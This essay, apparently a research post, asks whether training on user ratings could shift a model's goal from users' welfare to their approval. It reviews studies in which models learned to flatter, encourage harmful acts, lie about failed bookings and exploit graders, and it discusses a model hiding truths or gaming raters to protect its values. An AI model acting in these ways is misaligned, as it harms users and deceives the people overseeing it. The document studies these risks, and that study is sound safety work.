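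However, Skade warns that current language models don't work this way, and that what a critic learned might be a lot messier. The toy critic starts from nothing, whereas a language model has no separate critic and starts from human writing, including much reasoning by people who care about telling the truth. Skade thinks this starting point probably contributes significantly to current models being mostly nice, but is unsure how long the effect will last as developers do more reinforcement learning. The health assistant could similarly start with some concern for patients' welfare.

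### An example with 10,000 ratings

Suppose the company has 10,000 pieces of advice, and patients have labeled each one good or bad. In 9,700 cases, welfare and approval imply the same label, and the patient gives it. In the other 300, they imply different labels, as with the sleeping pills. The patients' labels match approval in 270 of these cases and welfare in 30, perhaps because a few patients have read about the drug. Approval then predicts 99.7% of all labels correctly, and welfare predicts 97.3%.

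This looks like a small difference, but it adds up. If a learner assumes that a concept has the same error rate *e* in every case, its average log loss is

*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits per case. This is roughly how much information someone would still need to write down the labels if they already had the concept's predictions.

| | Approval | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 30 | 270 |
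| Error rate | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Log loss per case | 0.029 bits | 0.179 bits |
| Log loss over 10,000 cases | 295 bits | 1,791 bits |

The gap is about 0.15 bits per case, or 1,500 bits in total. One can also measure a concept's complexity in bits, as the length of its shortest description. A learner optimized for the best combination of simplicity and fit would choose welfare only if welfare were at least 1,500 bits simpler. About 47 parameters hold that much at 32 bits each, and a large network has billions of parameters. If the network already represents both concepts, the description only has to specify which one to use. The gap also grows with the data. With 100,000 ratings of the same kind, it would be 15,000 bits, while the length of each concept's description would stay the same.

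Now suppose patients label the 300 split cases at random, half according to approval and half according to welfare. Each concept makes 150 errors and has a total log loss of about 1,124 bits, so approval no longer has an advantage. (In a real sample the split might be 159 to 141, which would give one concept a lead of about 110 bits, but that concept would be welfare as often as approval.) For the neighboring concept to predict consistently better, the labels have to favor it in the cases where the two concepts disagree.

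The 1,500-bit figure also depends heavily on assuming a constant error rate. Under that assumption, the learner using welfare is 97.3% confident in its predictions about the sleeping pills, where patients actually go against them nine times out of ten. A learner that used welfare but knew which cases were unreliable could treat those 300 as coin flips, which would take one bit each. A learner using approval with the same knowledge would need about 141 bits for them, so the gap would be only about 160 bits. But to know which cases are unreliable, the first learner needs some idea of where approval differs from welfare. It could then do better by predicting that patients will go against welfare in those cases, and with only two possible labels this is the same as predicting approval.

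Christiano and colleagues ask how many labeling errors training could tolerate and still produce the intended concept. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, they say, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is clearly tolerable. This claim applies when something else, such as simplicity, already favors honesty. They think careful labeling could achieve very low error rates. The health company in the example relies on whatever stars its patients give, and those go against welfare in 270 cases out of 10,000, far more than 1 in 10,000.

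### When a model earns the signal

In reinforcement learning, the health assistant gives advice instead of predicting labels, and training strengthens whatever led to well-rated advice. With the same numbers, advice based on approval gets a good rating 99.7% of the time, compared with 97.3% for advice based on welfare. Wentworth's argument is essentially the same. He argues that a model would end up motivated by ratings even if it had a perfectly good concept of human happiness, because pursuing ratings gets more reward wherever ratings and happiness differ in training.

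The behavioral selection model of Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, from which the idea of fitness-seekers comes, treats the question as one of cause and effect. For the health assistant, one can draw the relevant causes as a graph:

concept the choice depends on → advice → stars → recorded reward → strength of that dependence

The advice affects both the patient's rating and the patient's health, but the resulting health can't affect the rating because the rating comes first. Training therefore strengthens a dependence on welfare only through advice that patients also like. It can strengthen a dependence on approval even when the advice they like doesn't improve their health.

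But the graph supports approval no more than anything else that would produce the same advice, such as aiming at the recorded reward or a simple habit of reassuring anxious people. We can't infer a particular goal from the graph without knowing which of these the network can learn most easily, so the argument still depends on the third premise.

Cotra makes a related argument about honesty. Her hypothetical AI could be straightforwardly honest, or it could "play the training game" by doing whatever gets the most reward, including lying to evaluators who are wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained it in the 1400s and it found out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably have gotten more reward for hiding this. Honesty can at best get as much reward as playing the training game, and only if the training data contain no case in which the model could see that dishonesty would get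 more. Even then, the model might not turn out honest.

Some people have told Cotra that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy, so that training would find it even at some cost in reward. She thinks it is dangerous to rely on training being powerful enough to produce a transformative AI but too weak to find an obvious strategy that earns more reward. In her *Appendices* she says she would change her mind if researchers could show that a pretrained model recognizes red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. They would need many such results in different areas. The CoinRun agent isn't an example, because running to the end of the level earned as much reward in training as aiming for the coin.

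Cotra's demand is reasonable for a model that already considers both strategies and can act on either, but it seems too strict for a model that has only ever acted on one, because training can't reward a strategy that never influences an answer.

### Whether the goal changes with the advice

Alex Turner raised this kind of objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward in reinforcement learning shapes an agent's habits of thought but need not become the agent's goal. When the woman with the sprained ankle gives five stars, the update strengthens whatever computation produced the advice. If that computation was about ankles and rest, the assistant gets better at thinking about them. Thoughts about stars get stronger only if they occur and contribute to the answer.

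This is a good reason to doubt that the 9,700 ordinary cases push the assistant toward approval. In the split cases, however, when the assistant warns the man about his pills because it cares about his health, he gives the answer two stars, and the update weakens whatever produced it. When the assistant instead reassures a similar patient, it gets five stars. Turner's argument doesn't establish whether this strengthens a general dependence on approval, which would be retargeting, or only a tendency to be reassuring about pills, which would not.

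A commenter on the dialogue finds Turner's arguments convincing for training like ChatGPT's, in which a model imitates people and then gets feedback on individual actions, but not for very different kinds of AI. Steven Byrnes considers one of these other kinds in *Reward button alignment*. He expects it would be fairly easy to make an AI want someone to press its reward button. The press is a conspicuous event that comes right before every reward, so the AI can learn to want it much more easily than something abstract like being helpful. This seems to apply less to the health assistant, which finishes its answer before the patient chooses a rating. Its idea of the rating has to come from what it knows about patients.

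The order in which a model learns things might also protect the intended concept. Tyre suggests that early in training an AI has no clear model of the rating process, so it first picks up simpler motives such as not hurting people. Some of these motives could remain once it can understand how people rate it. It might then even give raters the answers they want so that training doesn't change those motives, though Tyre says this scenario seems bizarre. Wentworth replies that an AI is general to the extent that it plans using concepts instead of relying on fixed urges, and he expects urges to matter less for AIs than for humans. But he admits that this depends on how AI develops, and Tyre points out that GPT-4 was already fairly general, even though it looked to him more like a pile of overlapping heuristics.

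Pretraining complicates Tyre's suggestion, since a language model has already learned a fair amount about what people like before anyone rates its answers. But it could still start using the intended concept before it starts using approval. If the company first trains the assistant to imitate good doctors, its advice may well depend on welfare by the time the star ratings start. Approval then has to displace a concept that already works in 97.3% of cases.

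Training could also handle the remaining cases by keeping the assistant's concern for welfare and adding an exception, such as reassuring people who want more of a drug they already take. If this exception covered 240 of the 270 cases in which patients went against welfare, and applied nowhere else, the assistant would make 30 errors, as many as if it followed approval. A short rule could take very few bits to specify, whereas memorizing the exceptions one at a time would not be worthwhile, because identifying those 270 cases out of 10,000 takes nearly 1,790 bits.

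Whether a few rules are enough depends on how varied the errors are. If nearly all of them involve sleeping pills, a single exception covers them, and we have little reason to expect a new goal. If patients mark down unwelcome advice about drugs, diets, alcohol, surgery and many other topics, the assistant would need a long list of exceptions, while approval covers all of these and also topics that haven't come up yet. Skade considers a third outcome quite plausible, in which the learned values are a messy kludge of patterns that happen to predict reward, rather than welfare with exceptions or approval.

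The pressure toward approval also gets weaker as split cases become rarer. If there are 30 of them in 10,000 instead of 300, and the same share of labels follows approval, the gap in log loss falls from 1,500 bits to about 230. The advantage in ratings falls from 2.4 percentage points to 0.24. Updates that make the assistant clearer or better informed could easily be larger, and the company might stop training before such a small advantage had much effect.

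However, many training methods respond to the difference between the expected reward and the actual one, so once the assistant handles the ordinary cases well, those cases may produce hardly any updates. Cases where patients dislike good advice still produce unexpected rewards, so they could account for a large share of what the assistant learns late in training, even if they are a small share of its conversations.

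The calculations in bits describe an ideal learner that considers both concepts, tracks how well each fits, and discards the worse one. If it started undecided, this learner would finish the 10,000 cases with odds of about 2¹⁵⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of approval. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, changes one network in small steps instead of comparing hypotheses, and each step has to look like an improvement on the current network. If the first steps toward approval make ordinary advice worse, training may never take them. If they do help, training still doesn't have to remove the concern for welfare, which gives the right answer in nearly every conversation. The assistant could end up depending on both concepts, with approval deciding the outcome only when patients really don't want to hear the truth.

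## Evidence from models trained on human approval

If the health assistant tells the man with the sleeping pills not to worry, there are at least three possible explanations. Its goal may have become human approval. It may have a habit of reassuring people, regardless of the ratings it predicts. Or it may be trying to give him what he wants but have misread his request for medical advice as a request for comfort.

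New information about the user could distinguish these explanations. If the assistant learned that he wants an honest medical opinion but will rate it badly, it would switch to the warning only if it had misjudged him. If it learned instead that he gives one star to false comfort, an assistant that aims at approval would also switch, but one acting from habit probably wouldn't. Most experiments on approval don't include such checks, so their results tend to fit more than one explanation.

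### Training on simulated users

The closest experiment to the health company's training comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round of conversations, a training method called KTO made answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely, and the updated model went into the next round. The conversations came from four settings:

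| Setting | What tends to earn a thumbs-up | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting something harmful that the user wants to do, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool has failed, which the user can't see | Claim that the booking worked, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
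| Advice | The user tries something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user's political views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

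In these first runs, every user rewarded the harmful answers, which is implausible for therapy, where many people would presumably give a good rating to a hard truth. So Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. The larger group, whose descriptions suggested that they were independent, gave good ratings to sound advice. The smaller group, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when the smaller group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while treating everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller percentages, and it didn't require telling the model that anyone was gullible.

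In the earlier example with 10,000 ratings, welfare and approval disagreed in 3% of cases, and it was unclear whether so few disagreements would affect a real network. In this experiment, disagreement in 2% of cases was enough to change the model's behavior in exactly those cases.

Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran their models on two public benchmarks for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and on one for toxic language. Even models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harm, the model's scores were no different from the original model's. This is probably because the harmful behavior depends on cues about the user that general benchmarks don't contain. A language model acting as a judge could spot the more blatant cases, but only when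 it saw conversations like the ones in training, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, although it improved the benchmark scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the trained model from lying about bookings. But the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

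These results could reflect a changed goal concept. The model went from giving sound advice to giving harmful advice, as retargeting would predict. The learned behavior also carried over to other topics within a setting, and often to other settings, which is evidence against a narrow habit tied to particular words. But a broader habit, such as encouraging whatever a dependent person wants to do, would also explain the results. Changing the description of the user doesn't distinguish a changed goal from this broader habit, because that description predicted the ratings throughout training. A test to distinguish them would have to keep the description fixed and convince the model that this particular dependent user gives a thumbs-down to encouragement.

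Williams and colleagues gave one of the therapy models a private scratchpad, which it had not had during training. Its written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Taken alone, this would favor the third explanation, an honest mistake. However, the justifications sometimes depended on misreading the user's situation, and the reasoning about the same user changed when the researchers gave that user the traits of someone who rewards encouragement. An honest mistake would be unlikely to match the ratings so well. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and they warn that such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

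These were 2024 models. The researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, but even the largest of those, with 27 billion parameters, is small and old by current standards. No one seems to have published a direct replication with newer models.

### How real people rate advice

Another weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real people reward harmful answers, and several studies from 2026 support this.

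Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming that someone is the victim of a conspiracy. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in separate data from users who had chosen to give feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers measured the potential for harm and usually couldn't see what happened to the user afterwards. Still, the simulated therapy users were meant to represent roughly this pattern.

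*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides the strongest evidence that pleasing people can differ from benefiting them. The researchers first tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

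They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model that either endorsed their actions or didn't. Those who got the endorsing model were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across all three experiments, participants who got endorsing answers rated them 9–15% higher in quality and were more likely to say they would return to the same adviser, by 13% in the conversations about real conflicts.

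The experiment on real conflicts measured people's intentions but didn't follow their relationships, and someone who apologizes less after a quarrel isn't necessarily worse off. The model was also given only one side of each conflict. The evidence of harm is clearer in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in disputes that the Reddit community had already judged, and the effects were larger. None of the experiments involved training a model. They support the premise that approval differs from what is good for people in predictable ways, but they don't show what a model trained on that approval would learn to pursue.

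More flattery doesn't always bring more approval, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy with it or get feedback on emails they had written. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But they didn't rate the most sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without special instructions, so training on their approval would have penalized frankness without rewarding extreme flattery. The final emails were about equally good in every group, so the accurate version had no detectable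 advantage on the only outcome that could show a benefit to users.

It also matters who gives the ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. For each one they calculated how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable:

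| Dataset | All claims by users | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The figures are percentage points. Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the user was right. It becomes a problem in the last column, where website users strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morality and relationships, while the annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred disagreement. The health company's patients are probably most like the website users, since both groups rate answers to their own questions.

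### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

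The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behavior had looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and people's preferences between answers, so it could miss much the same problems as the new training signal. A test that asked patients whether they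 liked the health company's assistant would have the same weakness.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the same update, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post gives evidence about what the model's choices depended on. Either a learned tendency to agree and encourage or a goal of pleasing users would explain everything OpenAI describes. The emergency change to the instructions reduced much of the harm, which suggests that the behavior was sensitive to instructions. That fits an honest mistake about what was wanted somewhat better than a firmly established goal of approval, but instructions can suppress habits too. OpenAI also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so even the contribution of the thumbs-up signal is uncertain.

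Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, although the reward came from an AI judge with written criteria instead of from users. They picked 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, with a judge that rewarded the value and a second copy with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models rewarded for the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the two copies was in the same direction for all 20 values. On average, it grew steadily during training, from about a third of a percentage point after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000.

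The three-point effect is modest, given that the researchers chose the values to produce an effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Some of the criteria also openly rewarded sycophancy. For example, those for social harmony favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. A model can satisfy such criteria by becoming a little more agreeable in general, so the experiment gives no reason to think the model learned a new goal rather than a habit.

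### Mistakes about what people want

A model that sincerely tries to serve people still has to work out what they care about, and there is some evidence that models do this badly. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that has understood the patient will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has noticed only the surface pattern will recommend family doctors.

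Their test works the same way. A model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers options that pair a certain deep value with a certain superficial feature. For example, the user might prefer formally worded options that avoid harm over informal ones that favor a different value. The superficial features are then swapped, and the model has to predict whether the user will choose the informal option that avoids harm or the formal one that favors the other value. The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the deep value, so guessing would give 0.50.

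The average over nine models was 0.30, and every model scored below chance. The models came from the Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 families, all of which are now old. Larger models did slightly worse overall, but the smaller model did better in only three of five comparisons within a family, so there isn't much of a trend. More examples didn't help. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and telling them explicitly to follow the deep value raised it only to 0.33.

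In the example choices, the value and the surface feature predict the user's behavior equally well. The benchmark therefore tests which concept a model relies on when the evidence favors neither, whereas the general argument for retargeting needs a neighboring concept that predicts *better*. The low scores are evidence against the hope that models will find the deeper concept by default. But following the surface feature isn't strictly an error when the examples support both, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. The models also did well on related tasks where they were told which values the options expressed, so they seem to have trouble inferring the value. The experiment involved no training, and the models were predicting someone else's choices, so the result is about their inferences and not their own goals.

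Wrong inferences about users may also explain some flattery. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes asking models what they assume about a user. On datasets of personal questions, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation." The researchers found directions in the models' activations that matched such assumptions, and could make a model more or less sycophantic by moving its activations along them. They also found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person. A model that learned about conversation from people talking to each other could easily miss this difference.

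Changing a model's picture of the user while keeping the question the same comes close to the test for a goal concept. If the answer changes, the answer doesn't come from a fixed habit that ignores the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found similar evidence in 14 models. Adding a short profile of the user before the question made the models wrongly agree more often, by about 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The models also gave in to users who didn't seem open to disagreement in 34% of cases, compared with 14% for the most open users, though the two groups also sent different messages.

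But someone who comes for validation will usually rate it highly too, so a model that aims at approval and a model that tries to give people what they came for would both flatter more when they believe the user wants validation. To tell the two models apart, researchers would need users whose wishes and ratings conflict, such as a writer who asks for blunt criticism of his novel but is known to give one star to anyone who provides it. A model that aims at approval would praise the novel.

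## How the switch could happen suddenly

When Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot on simulated users, it began to encourage harmful behavior within a few rounds. A sudden change in behavior like this could mean that the model's goal changed suddenly too, but it can also happen when the goal changed long before or never changed.

### Three kinds of sudden change

Suppose doctors complain about the health assistant's advice roughly once a month, and then fifty of them complain in a single week.

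The cause could be *fast retargeting*. In that case, the company trained the assistant further that week, and the assistant's choices came to depend on ratings instead of welfare.

A switch that looks sudden could also be *late exposure*. The assistant's goal may have changed months earlier, perhaps quite slowly, while it was answering questions about sprained ankles and hay fever, for which welfare and approval lead to the same advice. Then a sleep clinic started sending its patients to the assistant, and many of them wanted to hear that more pills would be fine, so the two goals now led to different advice.

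The switch could also come from a *new belief*. The assistant had aimed for high ratings since early in its training, but it assumed that patients would mark it down for careless advice about drugs. Then the company gave it a summary of past ratings, which showed that patients rated reassurance highly. Its goal and weights stayed the same, but different advice now served that goal.

The company could tell these apart by asking old checkpoints about the sleeping pills, giving each the same information about ratings. After fast retargeting, the advice would change between two neighboring checkpoints. With late exposure, checkpoints from months ago would already give the bad advice. With a new belief, old checkpoints would start reassuring the man once they saw the summary, and the current checkpoint would go back to warning him if the company convinced it that patients punish false comfort.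 Frequent tests during training could catch fast retargeting, but they could easily miss a problem that appears only when the assistant learns something new after release.

Even a change between neighboring checkpoints may come from a slow change in the weights. Suppose the assistant scores each possible answer as

*a* × (expected benefit to the patient) + *b* × (expected rating)

and gives the answer with the highest score. If each training step raises *b* by the same tiny amount, the answer about the pills stays the same for thousands of steps and then flips in one.

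*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) studied jumps of this sort in several small language models trained to complete ten sentences with one of two near-synonyms, such as "ashes" instead of "rubble." The measure of how firmly a model had settled on the right word sometimes jumped in a single training step. The jumps still occurred when the researchers froze the vectors that represent the words, so a rearrangement of those vectors couldn't have caused them. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attribute the jumps to the final function that converts a model's internal scores into probabilities. However, freezing the word vectors doesn't rule out a fast change in the layers that were still training, and ten sentences are a very small test. The health company could still guard against mistaking a gradual change for a sudden one by recording how strongly each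 checkpoint favors the warning over the reassurance, not just which one it gives.

### Changing which concept drives the choice

Retargeting could be fast because pretraining has probably already given the assistant concepts of both welfare and approval. It would be implausible if the assistant first had to learn what patients like. In the scoring formula above, training would only have to lower *a* and raise *b*. Retargeting a real network would take more than changing two numbers, because many parts contribute to a choice, but it could still be a much smaller change than building a new concept.

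A useful change to a model's weights can be small. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common training method, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix. One vector determines which pattern in the activations the adapter responds to, and the other determines what it adds to the activations. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. If one direction in the activations represents expected approval, and another favors giving a particular answer, a rank-1 adapter could connect them.

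This makes fast retargeting possible in principle, but training still has to find the connection, and the change has to improve the training signal along the way.

### Evidence from emergent misalignment

The best evidence that a small amount of training can redirect a model broadly comes from *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain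 it.

One explanation is that the training activates a *persona*, a character with its own dispositions and beliefs that a language model can enact. A model trained on a lot of fiction can write as a villain, and villains are more likely than helpful assistants to give people insecure code. Making the model more villainous therefore improves its predictions of the training answers, but it also changes its answers about dictators.

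Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into components that people can try to interpret. One of the 2.1 million components responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" component made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better. Rewarding bad advice during reinforcement learning also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned. A reward carries much less information than a full example answer, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

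Nadaf tested this suggestion by looking for the persona before any harmful training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with the speaker described as cautious. The model's activations differed between the two readings in similar ways across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while blocking the directions in which the activations differed. This reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

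Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. All the results also come from one model. Still, these results and the OpenAI experiments make it fairly likely that training can produce a broad change by using something the model already represents.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, they found a *phase transition*, in which the adapter learned a direction for misalignment over a narrow window of training steps. The same paper describes a study by Arnold and Lörch, who found that behavior changed substantially later than the peak in the size of the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. An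 abrupt change inside a model could therefore happen some time before it appears in the model's answers. In other experiments, broad misalignment rose at about the point when a model began to hack its rewards.

The change can also be quick to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, covering about 120 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. If goal concepts are as easy to change, a developer who notices retargeting early might be able to undo it with a little data that favors the intended concept. More star ratings would not serve this purpose, because they don't favor that concept.

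### Why this is only an analogy

Emergent misalignment is a change of character, which need not involve a change of goal concept. A model that plays a villain might be pursuing harm, or it might just be producing the sort of text villains produce. None of these experiments tested whether the models' choices had come to depend on different beliefs.

The training data also differ. Every answer in the insecure-code data is bad, whereas star ratings in the earlier example conflict with welfare in only 3% of cases. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers, and visible misalignment appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. By this comparison, 3% would be far too little to cause visible misalignment. But at 5%, the toxic persona component was already substantially more active, even though the models still showed no misalignment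 in behavioral tests. Williams and colleagues also changed a model's behavior toward a small group of users when only 2% of users rewarded harm, so the threshold for one kind of change may be a poor guide to the threshold for another.

Whether a model reuses an existing persona also depends on how developers train it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code in two ways. When they trained only a low-rank adapter, 3.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When they updated all the weights, only 0.3% were, and the model's activations moved slightly away from the persona. They argue that a small adapter has little room to learn the details of insecure coding, so the persona is a useful shortcut, while a model that can change all its weights can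 learn the narrow task directly.

If the same is true of goals, a company that updates all of its assistant's weights may be less likely to cause retargeting. The assistant could learn several exceptions to its concern for patients, such as reassuring people about sleeping pills, instead of switching to approval. But updating all the weights on openly harmful medical advice still produced misaligned answers to general questions over 20% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also summarizes work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), which found that training reaches general misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to one subject.

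### A toy model of reward-seeking

In *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, Meinke turns the behavioral selection model into equations for how a rare way of thinking can take over during reinforcement learning. In a share *p* of its attempts at a task, an AI reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. In its other attempts, it uses ordinary skills that are specific to the task. Let *s* be the average reward of the reward-seeking attempts, and *l* the average reward of the others. The expected reward is

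*R* = *p s* + (1 − *p*) *l*

and the difference *s* − *l* is the *skill gap*.

A share has to stay between 0 and 1, so Meinke writes it as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, of a variable *z* that can take any value:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose training changes *z* in proportion to how much a small increase in *z* would raise the expected reward. Raising *z* slightly raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, and raising *p* slightly raises *R* by *s* − *l* times as much. With a learning rate of 1, this gives

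d*z*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*)

When reward-seeking is rare, training has few reward-seeking attempts to reinforce, so *z* barely moves. The sigmoid is also nearly flat there, so *p* barely responds to *z*. Rarity therefore slows the growth of *p* twice:

d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)²(*s* − *l*)

With the same skill gap, *p* grows more than 60,000 times as fast at 50% as it does at 0.1%. To find how long each stage takes, hold the skill gap at 1 and define

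*F*(*p*) = 2 ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + 1/(1 − *p*) − 1/*p*

Going from a share *p*₁ to a share *p*₂ then takes *F*(*p*₂) − *F*(*p*₁) units of time. Starting at 0.1%, the share develops as follows:

| Time | Share of reward-seeking attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 0.2% |
| 900 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,026 | 90% |
| 1,100 | 99% |

It takes about 1,000 units to get from 0.1% to 10%, and only about 27 more to get to 90%. A developer who tested the AI every 100 units would see 1%, then 10%, then 99%.

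A time unit doesn't correspond to any fixed number of training steps, so the ratio between the two periods is more informative than their lengths. A skill gap of 1 is unrealistic if rewards range from 0 to 1, because reward-seeking would always have to succeed and ordinary skill would always have to fail. A smaller gap lengthens every period by the same factor. In the example with 10,000 ratings, the gap between advice based on approval and advice based on welfare was 0.024. If we treat these as the two kinds of attempt and again start with a share of 0.1%, the slow period takes about 42,000 units and the fast one about 1,100. About 2% of the assistant's advice would be based on approval after 40,000 units, and about 93% after 43,000.

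So a small gap delays the switch, but the switch is just as abrupt relative to the wait before it. The company could test its assistant late in training, find almost nothing wrong, train it for 8% longer, and release a model that nearly always aims at ratings. If the company stopped at 40,000 units, it would avoid the switch but wouldn't know how close it had been.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a 2026 post from an AI safety research group, describes similar behavior. An AI can either try to do its tasks properly, which works 80% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the grader, which always works. If it starts out much more likely to do the tasks properly, it first gets better at that and then, with enough further training, turns sharply toward the exploit. When the two options earn the same reward, however, the one that starts out more common becomes even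 more so, which means an early concern for welfare would persist.

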